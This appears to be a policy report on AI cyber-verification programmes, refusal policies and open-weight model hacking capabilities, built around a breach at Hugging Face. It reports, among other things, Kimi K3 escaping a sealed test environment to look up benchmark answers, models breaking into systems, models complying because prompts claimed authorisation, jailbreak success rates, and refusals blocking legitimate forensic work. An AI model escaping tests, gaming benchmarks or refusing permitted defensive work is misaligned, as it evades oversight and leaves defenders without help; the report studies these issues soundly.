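| Everyone | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| Verified | 7,840 | 10 | 0.13% |
| Not verified | 1,960 | 190 | 8.8% |

The company can now help the verified group with requests it used to block. But attackers make up a larger share of the unverified group, because most of the defenders have left it. A successful programme therefore gives the company a reason to be stricter with unverified users, including defenders who haven't applied yet. The numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever defenders are more likely than attackers to get verified.

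### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so verified users have to switch models when Fable blocks a request.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
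| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Defense Access requires fairly little evidence. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. They must attest that they use multi-factor authentication and that they replace their API keys (the credentials programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they will need phishing-resistant authentication, and long-lived keys will no longer work.

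Applicants for Red Team Access have to show that they do this work professionally. A testing firm can, for example, offer an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Organisations must also attest that they carry out background checks. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

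Everyone in the programme has to let Anthropic retain their data, unless their organisation has an exemption. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. It warns that verified users may still run into refusals and blocks on work their tier allows.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red

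OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work, including incident response and malware analysis, and Red is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research. The safeguards each tier loosens depend on the model, according to OpenAI's guidance.

| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
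| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A responder with only Blue therefore has to choose between OpenAI's newest models and looser safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals under Blue.

Approval doesn't change the safeguards by itself, because OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. In an organisation, an administrator first has to enable it for particular staff or projects, and the change can take about 15 minutes to take effect. The user then has to turn it on for the request, with a switch in OpenAI's Codex app or a setting in the program that calls the model. A responder who misses either step gets the standard safeguards and may conclude that approval made no difference.

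The extra steps are useful because they let a company keep the looser model away from most of its staff and from any product its customers use. Anthropic similarly requires administrators of its larger business accounts to assign access to particular roles or workspaces, though access on its individual and Team plans starts automatically.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often models completed offensive requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting past a login, under different tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0% under Red.

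Blue made so little difference because it removes the separate filter but leaves in place the refusals OpenAI trained into the model. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps someone reading a log, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a similar figure for forensic work.

One of OpenAI's sample prompts asked for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Both a forensic examiner and a thief could use such a program. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied although the prompt didn't mention permission, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without Blue. Under Red, OpenAI relies mostly on what it knows about the user.

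### How the programmes grew

Anthropic started the CVP in mid-April 2026, according to the security website AppSec Santa (2026), shortly after launching Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations whose data Anthropic had agreed not to keep. By July the CVP offered one level of access to Opus and Sonnet.

Mythos remained harder to get. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for the preview version of Mythos, and that Anthropic extended access to more than 200 companies and governments in early June. On October 6, Anthropic introduced the three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the project's existing members will move to Specialized Access.

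OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber. It already existed in April, when OpenAI limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders. By mid-June, OpenAI was offering them looser safeguards on GPT-5.5 for malware analysis and similar work. In August, it split the programme into Blue and Red.

Google followed in September with the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced more than 650 partners, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Partners may use a specialised Gemini model for tasks such as malware analysis and reverse engineering. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google runs background checks on them. The document describes no route for individuals.

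### A company breached tonight

Suppose a company discovers a break-in on a Friday night and has no prior approval. An owner or administrator of its Claude account has to submit the application, so the responders must first find one. The company must also attest to its login security when the break-in has given it strong reason to doubt that security.

Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which would be Sunday night. In July its target was two business days, which would have meant Tuesday. Hugging Face's AI analysis took hours, so a two-day wait could use up much of the time AI would have saved. If the company uses Claude through another firm's cloud service, access to Mythos may take about five more business days.

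The decision can come sooner. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But that was one person in the programme's early weeks, and a company can't plan its response around being approved that quickly.

OpenAI gives no target, saying only that timing "depends on the broader review and provisioning process". An administrator has to submit that application too, and then switch Daybreak on.

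While the company waits, it can use the ordinary models to sort alerts and patch known flaws, which may cover much of the first night's work. Those models are more likely to block analysis of the attacker's tools. In October Anthropic said its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis by users outside the programme.

Applying in advance avoids nearly all of this. The CVP was free in July, and a company with a security team could probably prepare the application for Defense Access in an afternoon. But companies without a security team are probably the least likely to apply in advance, and they may also need the most help.

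### A response firm working for clients

A breached company often calls in a specialist firm, which may already have approval. But ordinary CVP approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To cover client work, the firm must apply separately for each service it offers, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. A firm with no approval would therefore wait roughly nine days if it wanted only Defense Access and Anthropic met both response targets.

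Under the rules for such a service, the firm's staff operate the model and review whatever they send to the client. The client can't prompt the model or see its raw output. This suits a written investigation report, but it may get in the way when the client's engineers want to question the evidence alongside the firm's staff. Serving clients without approval breaks the programme's terms and can get a firm removed from it.

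The firm goes through verification once for each service, not for each client. A company breached tonight may therefore get help fastest from a model that requires verification by hiring a firm that is already verified.

OpenAI also limits ordinary Daybreak approval to internal work and runs a separate scheme for firms with clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says approved partners can use its models in client work, including incident response. It names Accenture, IBM, PwC and CrowdStrike among the participants. Smaller firms can apply, but OpenAI gives no target for those decisions either.

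OpenAI's rules allow users to work on someone else's systems if they have explicit authorisation, but forbid extending Daybreak to customers. A consultant who uses Blue to read a client's logs seems to satisfy the first rule but might break the second. The safest reading is that the consultant needs to join the partner scheme.

### An independent researcher abroad

An independent researcher who reports flaws for bounties can get Anthropic's Defense Access with a paid plan and an identity document. Anthropic counts independent bounty work and coordinated disclosure as internal use, so the researcher doesn't need the separate approval for client work.

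Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. The two tasks overlap, because researchers often check a flaw by writing a proof of concept. Under American export rules, BIS lets a researcher send a foreign vendor a working exploit without a licence, but the researcher may not be able to get Claude's help to write it.

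OpenAI offers individuals only Blue, which requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and says it can't approve people where the programme is unavailable. Legitimate defenders may therefore be unable to prove that they are legitimate.

Users who fail verification can also struggle to find out why. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone apparently in Saudi Arabia reports failing the check about ten times with an identity card and a passport. OpenAI offers its ordinary services there, but the user could only guess that verification was limited by region.

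The researcher's country matters to Anthropic too. In October Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities elsewhere or could compel the applicant to give access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but Anthropic didn't name any countries, so researchers may have to apply to find out whether theirs counts against them.

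### Could Hugging Face have used a verified route?

Anthropic and OpenAI were both already verifying defenders when Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argued that no leading AI provider offered legitimate incident responders a verified way around its safeguards. Her claim, made a week after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, was wrong as a general statement. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reported it and repeated it in its own conclusion, although the article also mentions that OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the attack.

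Kelley's point about emergencies was stronger. Neither the CVP nor Trusted Access for Cyber offered a fast route for someone in the middle of a breach. That summer, neither programme's guidance listed incident response by name, although OpenAI's covered malware analysis and threat hunting.

Hugging Face said on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If it had applied to Anthropic on Monday and Anthropic had met its target response time, it would have had an answer on Wednesday. By Thursday, Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attacker's log and published its first findings. Approval on Wednesday might have helped with later checks but would probably have come too late for the main analysis.

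Earlier approval would have been more useful. Hugging Face would probably have qualified, since it has its own security team. But in July Anthropic offered verified access only for Opus and Sonnet, so approval would not have unblocked Fable, the other model that refused. It might have unblocked Opus, because the programme lifted blocks on work such as exploiting flaws, which the log would have resembled. However, Anthropic didn't promise to lift every block.

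Hugging Face could also have sought approval for GPT-5.5 before the breach. OpenAI brought the company into its programme only afterwards, to help it improve its defences.

Even with approval, the responders would have had to send the attacker's log to an outside company. Hugging Face avoided this by running GLM-5.2 itself. Cancelling the stolen passwords and keys first would have made the log safer to send, but the analysis was partly meant to find out which ones the attacker had touched.

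### How does this compare with License Exception ACE?

Like verified access, License Exception ACE sorts people by who they are and what they intend to do, but exporters judge for themselves whether they qualify. A defender who wants verified access has to wait for a company's approval, which makes the process more like applying for the individual licences that ACE was meant to replace.

AI companies have an advantage over export officials. Once a testing tool has shipped, neither the seller nor BIS can usually see what the buyer does with it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models on computers they or a cloud partner control, so they can monitor a verified user and cut off access. That should let them approve people on weaker evidence than an export official would want, though they may not correct a mistake in time, because a model can write an exploit in minutes.

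ACE is easier to predict than the AI companies' conditions. BIS publishes its country groups and responded to comments before settling the final wording, so a defender can work out before a breach whether ACE applies. The AI companies can change their conditions at any time. Anthropic's target for a first decision was two business days in July and seven in October, and is now two days for Defense Access. The latest change helps defenders, but another could make their response plans wrong within a month.

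### Do the checks leave out small defenders?

Established organisations are the easiest applicants to verify. Anthropic lets a smaller testing firm qualify for Red Team Access without an accreditation, but the firm must have been in business for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and recent evidence of client work. Two excellent researchers who started a firm last month would not qualify, although they could still apply for Defense Access.

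Both companies have offered small defenders some help. OpenAI invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to apply for subsidised access, though *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees neither money nor approval. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

Anthropic also argues that most defenders don't need direct access to its strongest model. It says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model themselves. A product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a patch or an alert is much safer. A hospital could buy such a product without having to prove its staff's expertise.

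A product that returns only patches works well for routine work, such as finding and fixing flaws in a hospital's own software. It is less suited to forensic work, where an investigator may not know what to ask until they have seen the evidence. For example, it can't explain why an intruder opened a particular file.

### What if an attacker gets verified?

A verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, because it has already passed the check. Attackers could steal an account, bribe an employee or set up a security firm. The spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025 claimed to work for security firms. With verification, they would need documents to support that claim, which a state could probably supply.

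Criminals already resell cheap AI usage on underground forums, according to a report linked in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This trade relies on promotional offers rather than verified accounts, so it shows only that there are buyers for access.

The companies try to make theft harder and less useful. A thief with a stolen password can't get into an individual Daybreak account without a second login method. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys gives a thief less time to use one. Its caps of 75 and 25 users make the higher tiers easier to supervise, but they can cause trouble in a crisis. On Anthropic's developer platform, a firm that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit, and administrators count towards the total.

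Strict login rules can lock out defenders too. Someone who loses their OpenAI security keys can use a recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours. If they have also lost the recovery key, they may lose the account permanently.

Verifying the user also does nothing to prevent the model's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards carries risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Its own staff, who would have passed an identity check, were running the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now encourages Daybreak users to isolate the model from live systems and to use an automatic reviewer that can block destructive actions.

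### Who gets to read the breach data?

Companies need records to monitor verified users, but the records of an investigation may contain passwords, patients' details or a client's secrets. An incident log full of attack commands seems quite likely to raise an automated safety flag. Anthropic requires human review of these flags by default, so its reviewers could end up reading parts of the records of a customer's breach.

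Anthropic offers two ways to limit this. An organisation with an existing exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the CVP for internal work without Anthropic keeping its data. A planned service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Neither is much use to a small company that needs help immediately.

OpenAI doesn't exempt customers from data retention when they join Daybreak, but customers that already have an exemption can keep it. For GPT-6 Cyber, those customers also need a system called Private Safety Processing. The policy is more flexible than a blanket rule, but customers have one more thing to arrange before a breach.

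### Can a rejected defender appeal?

In August OpenAI said its verification process "does not support retries or appeals". Some people can now try again, but support staff still can't override a decision or tell applicants which check they failed. Explaining a failure could help an attacker pass next time, but withholding the explanation makes it harder for an honest applicant to correct a mistake.

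OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to reapply under the current requirements. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one of them reports reapplying and being told that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was ineligible. The user says support confirmed that the fault had caused the original loss of access but couldn't restore the earlier approval.

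OpenAI hasn't said how many people lost access, or whether the fault also gave access to anyone who shouldn't have had it. One forum post can't establish how common the user's experience was, but it does show how a defender can do everything a company asks, lose access through the company's error, and have nobody who can restore it.

In July Anthropic had an appeal form and said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The form no longer appears in its current guidance, under which rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An incident response firm could therefore lose its main tool during a client's emergency because a monitoring system misclassified the client's logs.

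Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it approves for these programmes, how many legitimate ones it rejects by mistake or how often verified users abuse their access. Google's 650 partners and the 200 organisations that received Mythos indicate the scale of access, but not how accurately applicants are screened. Without error rates, defenders can't judge how likely they are to be wrongly rejected, and outsiders can't tell whether the companies could safely approve more people or approve them faster.

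## What is a restriction worth when similar models can be downloaded?

Someone who fails an AI company's identity check, or never applies, can download an open-weight model from another company and run it with no check. A block on a hosted model therefore protects people only where that model is better than what attackers can download. In late 2026 the best closed models were still much better than open-weight models at breaking into networks, but anyone could download a model good enough to analyse an attacker's log or turn a published patch into an attack.

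### What does the restricted model add?

A restricted model's gain is what someone can do with it beyond what they could do with the best freely available tool. Anthropic's severity scale uses this comparison for jailbreaks, and the comparison works equally well for judging blocks.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes a test in which models tried to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice, for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it for none, so blocking this kind of exploit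 writing in closed models withheld a capability that attackers could not download.

The gain can shrink when a better open-weight model is released, even if the restricted model stays the same. In a simulated attack on a company network, the strongest closed models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, completed 11. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in late July, completed 17, which reduced the closed models' gain on this test from 17.5 steps to 11.5.

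For some work, restricting a hosted model probably gains close to nothing. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what the fixes repaired and built an attack that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who opened a web page. The attack worked against six recent releases. If a hosted model refuses to explain such a fix, a capable attacker loses little, but an administrator may struggle to decide how urgently to install it.

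A block like that hurts defenders more than attackers because defenders have less time to switch. Suppose it takes a day to set up a downloaded model. A group that spends three months planning a break-in loses about 1% of its time, while a responder with two days to find out what an intruder took loses half. The block may still stop attackers who won't bother to switch, but they are probably the less dangerous ones.

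### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in mid-2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks as one released nearly seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

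Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that downloadable models were six to seven months behind closed ones in October. The research group Epoch AI combines security tests into an index, on which the downloadable model GLM-5.3 scored 160. That put it between two closed models, GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. The leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had since reached 171. Some scores on the index are based on only a few tests.

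AISI and Epoch measured the gap differently, which may explain why it appears to have grown after July. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was only four to five months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how much the choice of method matters, though it uses an index of general ability rather than hacking. On that index, Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3.

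| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag at its release | Lag when measured later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months | |
| Mantell and Stewart, security index | GLM-5.3 | 4–5 months | 6–7 months (October) |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days (December) |

Closed models have also improved. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GLM-5.3 would very probably fail too, since it scores slightly below GPT-5.5, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol.

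Open-weight models seem to struggle most with long operations. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, attributes the remaining gap less to missing security knowledge than to difficulty continuing an attack after setbacks. Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

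These comparisons can overstate the advantage of closed models for an ordinary user, because AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests. An attacker with a public account or a responder without verified access has to get past those safeguards, so a weaker downloaded model may already be more useful to either of them.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from training

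Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The company said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
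| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot had strong reason to keep improving.

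The benefit to the public was smaller still. Without the cuts, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored 90.5%, but attackers could download DeepSeek's model, which had the best open-weight score in this comparison at 85.7%. Moonshot's cuts therefore denied them only the 4.8-point difference. Restraint by one developer also achieves little if others do the opposite. Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to get better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

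One advantage of removing knowledge from a model, rather than training it to refuse, is that the removal is presumably harder to undo. AISI notes that people with a model's weights can often reverse refusal training easily. To restore missing knowledge, they would have to collect the material and train the model on it.

The effect on defenders is unknown, since all the security scores Constantin reports are for attacks. An analyst recognises an exploit in a log partly from having studied others like it, so a model that has seen fewer attacks may miss more of them. The responder might get a confident but incomplete answer, with no refusal or notice to signal the gap. No verification programme could restore the missing skill. Moonshot could measure the effect by giving both versions of the model the same records from past break-ins and counting what each one missed.

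### What does a local model give a responder?

A responder who runs a model on their own machines doesn't have to get requests past a provider's classifier or send stolen passwords to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model halfway through an investigation. A model that is a few months behind may be good enough. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model Hugging Face fell back on was about as capable at security work as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

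A local model can still refuse requests because it keeps what it learned in training. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, which malware analysts do every day. AISI's testers overcame these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Hardware can be a serious obstacle to running a downloaded model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts Kimi K3's weights at 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, with 320 billion parameters to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Willison also describes a report of someone running a trillion-parameter model on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory, using software that reads parts of the model from disk as needed. This method is probably too slow to process thousands of log entries on the night of a breach.

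Defenders also need to check licences in advance. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence puts conditions on some commercial uses but exempts internal use, defined as use that doesn't make the software or its outputs available to third parties. An incident response firm that gives a client a report written with Kimi K3 may fall outside that exemption, and would then need to check whether any of the conditions apply. GLM-5.3 avoids this problem because Z.ai released it under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

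Without a provider monitoring the model, the responder has to monitor it. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests, and Kimi K3 escaped from a sealed test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Before connecting an AI agent to real data, organisations should decide who approves its access, who watches it and who can stop it, according to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited by TechInformed. For forensic work, it would be sensible to give the model a copy of the evidence on a machine with no internet connection.

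A company can test all of this on an old incident whose answers it already knows. It should choose a long one, because open-weight models are weakest on long tasks. A model that summarises 50 log entries perfectly may lose track of a stolen password after 5,000.

### Where could export controls still act?

Publishing a model's weights is the only kind of release that nobody can undo, yet export law generally doesn't restrict it. SIPRI explains that AI models may count as software or technology under the control lists, but the lists usually exempt both once they are in the public domain. So even if a list covered a particular model, a developer might need a licence to send the weights to one foreign company but not to post them publicly.

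The exemption makes sense for a textbook or an old hacking tool, because requiring a licence can't remove the copies people already have. It works less well for a new model, because publishing it creates the risk.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is one candidate, because the largest models need a lot of it for training and a fair amount for everyday use. But hardware controls can be evaded. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Governments could also regulate companies that host open-weight models for paying customers, since hosts can screen requests and keep records. However, hosts could move to a more lenient country, as some spyware vendors did, and an attacker with enough hardware can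 run a model without a host.

American export controls can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model, so some people in Washington wanted to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) argues that barring Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American ones that had refused to help.

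Sherman leaves out American open-weight models, which such a ban would presumably have allowed. But in December the best of them, Amazon Ergo, trailed the closed leaders by 177 days on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban would have set American defenders back about three months, while attackers abroad would have kept access to the same models.

### Is a delay of a few months worth having?

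When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it publicly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building complete exploits, came out in August, so the restriction gave defenders a head start of about four months.

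That is a substantial benefit, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in defending its own decision. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that each published fix can help attackers. A head start is most useful when software makers can ship fixes quickly.

Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tried the model. Two weeks is enough time to check a model's safeguards, but not to repair much of the world's software. The federal agency in the GeoServer case still had an unpatched server 24 days after the flaw became public, and its official patching deadline had not yet passed. Four months would have given it ample time to install the patch.

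### Do restrictions mainly handicap people who obey them?

Z.ai argues that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies, according to Baptista and Chen. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about criminals rather than defenders. He doubts that the restricted models matter most, because criminals can run GLM-5.2 without a provider monitoring them and use it to speed up many parts of their business at once.

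Anthropic's own tests lend this view some support. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of those techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. But an attacker who wants something GLM-5.3 can do has little reason to try to get past Claude's stronger safeguards. Some defenders don't have that alternative, because their employers forbid Chinese models or because they can't run one.

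The argument fails for abilities that no downloadable model has yet. No attacker can download a model that breaks into Zero Energy as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra does, so restricting that ability limits attackers as well as defenders. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, the restriction will lose much of its value by the middle of 2027. A block on analysing an attacker's log had lost most of its value by July 2026, when Hugging Face analysed one with a model that anyone could download.

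## How should a refusal policy separate forensic work from offensive use?

An AI company could let anyone use its models to analyze the evidence of an attack, and ask for proof of permission only when an answer would supply a new attack or act on a live system. No company appears to have published a policy quite like this, but researchers have proposed most of its parts.

### Judging the answer instead of the introduction

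The most detailed proposal comes from Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) had security experts rate requests on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help defence, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The experts had to ignore any purpose the user stated.

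Researchers gave three frontier models two versions of a request to collect files likely to contain passwords and then delete the logs. Only the introduction differed, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other. A policy based on content would treat both versions alike and, if it were cautious, would refuse both.

Ignoring purpose altogether probably goes too far, because a company can still refuse a user who admits to meaning harm.

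Claims of permission are an especially poor guide. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) found that small open-weight models refused harmless legal requests 2 to 20 times as often when users introduced themselves as, for example, defence lawyers. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian et al., 2026) found the opposite effect in eight models asked to attack websites, which often went ahead because their instructions called the work authorised. The same kind of claim can therefore lead a model to refuse an honest user or to help an attacker. Campbell wants the safeguard to receive authorisation as a signal from the company's own systems, "not just text in a prompt".

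OpenAI has also moved towards judging answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method, used for GPT-5, that scores the safety and helpfulness of the model's answers instead of sorting requests into safe and unsafe. OpenAI's policy on illegal activity now depends on whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action".

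This approach should particularly help investigators, because the material they submit is full of attacks but the answers they want usually aren't. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors that judge the text an AI agent reads with monitors that judge what the agent does. In one test, where malicious instructions reached the agent inside material such as an email, monitors of the text scored 0.52 and monitors of the agent's actions scored 0.99, with 0.5 being chance. The result is encouraging because an attacker's log is also hostile text that the model reads, but the study didn't include any investigations.

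### Five questions, in order

In their opinion piece about the Hugging Face breach, *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, Milner and Weinberger write that "no single signal can prove legitimate intent". They want safeguards to consider the user, the environment and the user's authority together. The procedure below does this with five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no | Basis |
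|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the request only read a record of past events? | Go to 2 | Go to 3 | Synthesis, drawing on a distinction Linder and colleagues suggest between advising and acting |
| 2. Does the answer explain or detect, without adding a working attack the user lacked? | Help | Go to 3 | Linder and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues; Anthropic's measure of capability gain |
| 3. Does the user control the target, or have permission from whoever does? | Go to 4 | Refuse and offer safer help | Jones and colleagues |
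| 4. Does verification or the account's history support that? | Go to 5 | Give a limited answer or check further | Existing access programmes |
| 5. Is the evidence strong enough, given the worst misuse? | Help | Check further or refuse | Linder and colleagues, for the rating of harm |

The order of the questions and the rule that a request can pass after two of them are both a synthesis, and no published test has included either. The questions are in this order because a company can answer the first two without knowing who the user is. A hospital that discovers a breach on a Friday night could have its logs read at once, and would need to prove its identity only if it asked for something more dangerous.

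Under this rule, a clear explanation of an exploit can help a skilled attacker build one. But people can already use downloadable models to explain most of what turns up in an ordinary attacker's log, so refusing would prevent little harm. If no available tool can explain an exploit, the company should treat a detailed explanation as part of a new attack and go on to the third question.

### How could a company check the answers?

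To find out whether a request acts on a live system, a company can check what the model can access. A model with a folder of files and no network connection can't break into anything, whatever the user types. The user could still copy an answer and run it elsewhere, so the second question is still necessary. Someone could also disguise an instruction as a log entry, but this won't help much if the safeguard examines the answer.

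For the second question, a separate checker can compare the model's answer with the evidence the user supplied. If the user submitted a complete exploit, explaining what it did adds less than adapting it to other machines. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) tested a separate checking step on a simpler problem, in which a model wrote database queries and had to respect each user's access rights. The step reduced the number of queries the system wrongly allowed. Database rules are written down in full, which makes a query easier to judge than an exploit.

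An attacker could pass off their own unfinished malware as a captured sample and hope that the explanation reveals why it doesn't work. The model can limit this by describing the sample without repairing it, though a careful attacker may still learn something from the description. This distinction between describing and repairing roughly matches the one Anthropic draws between reverse engineering and debugging.

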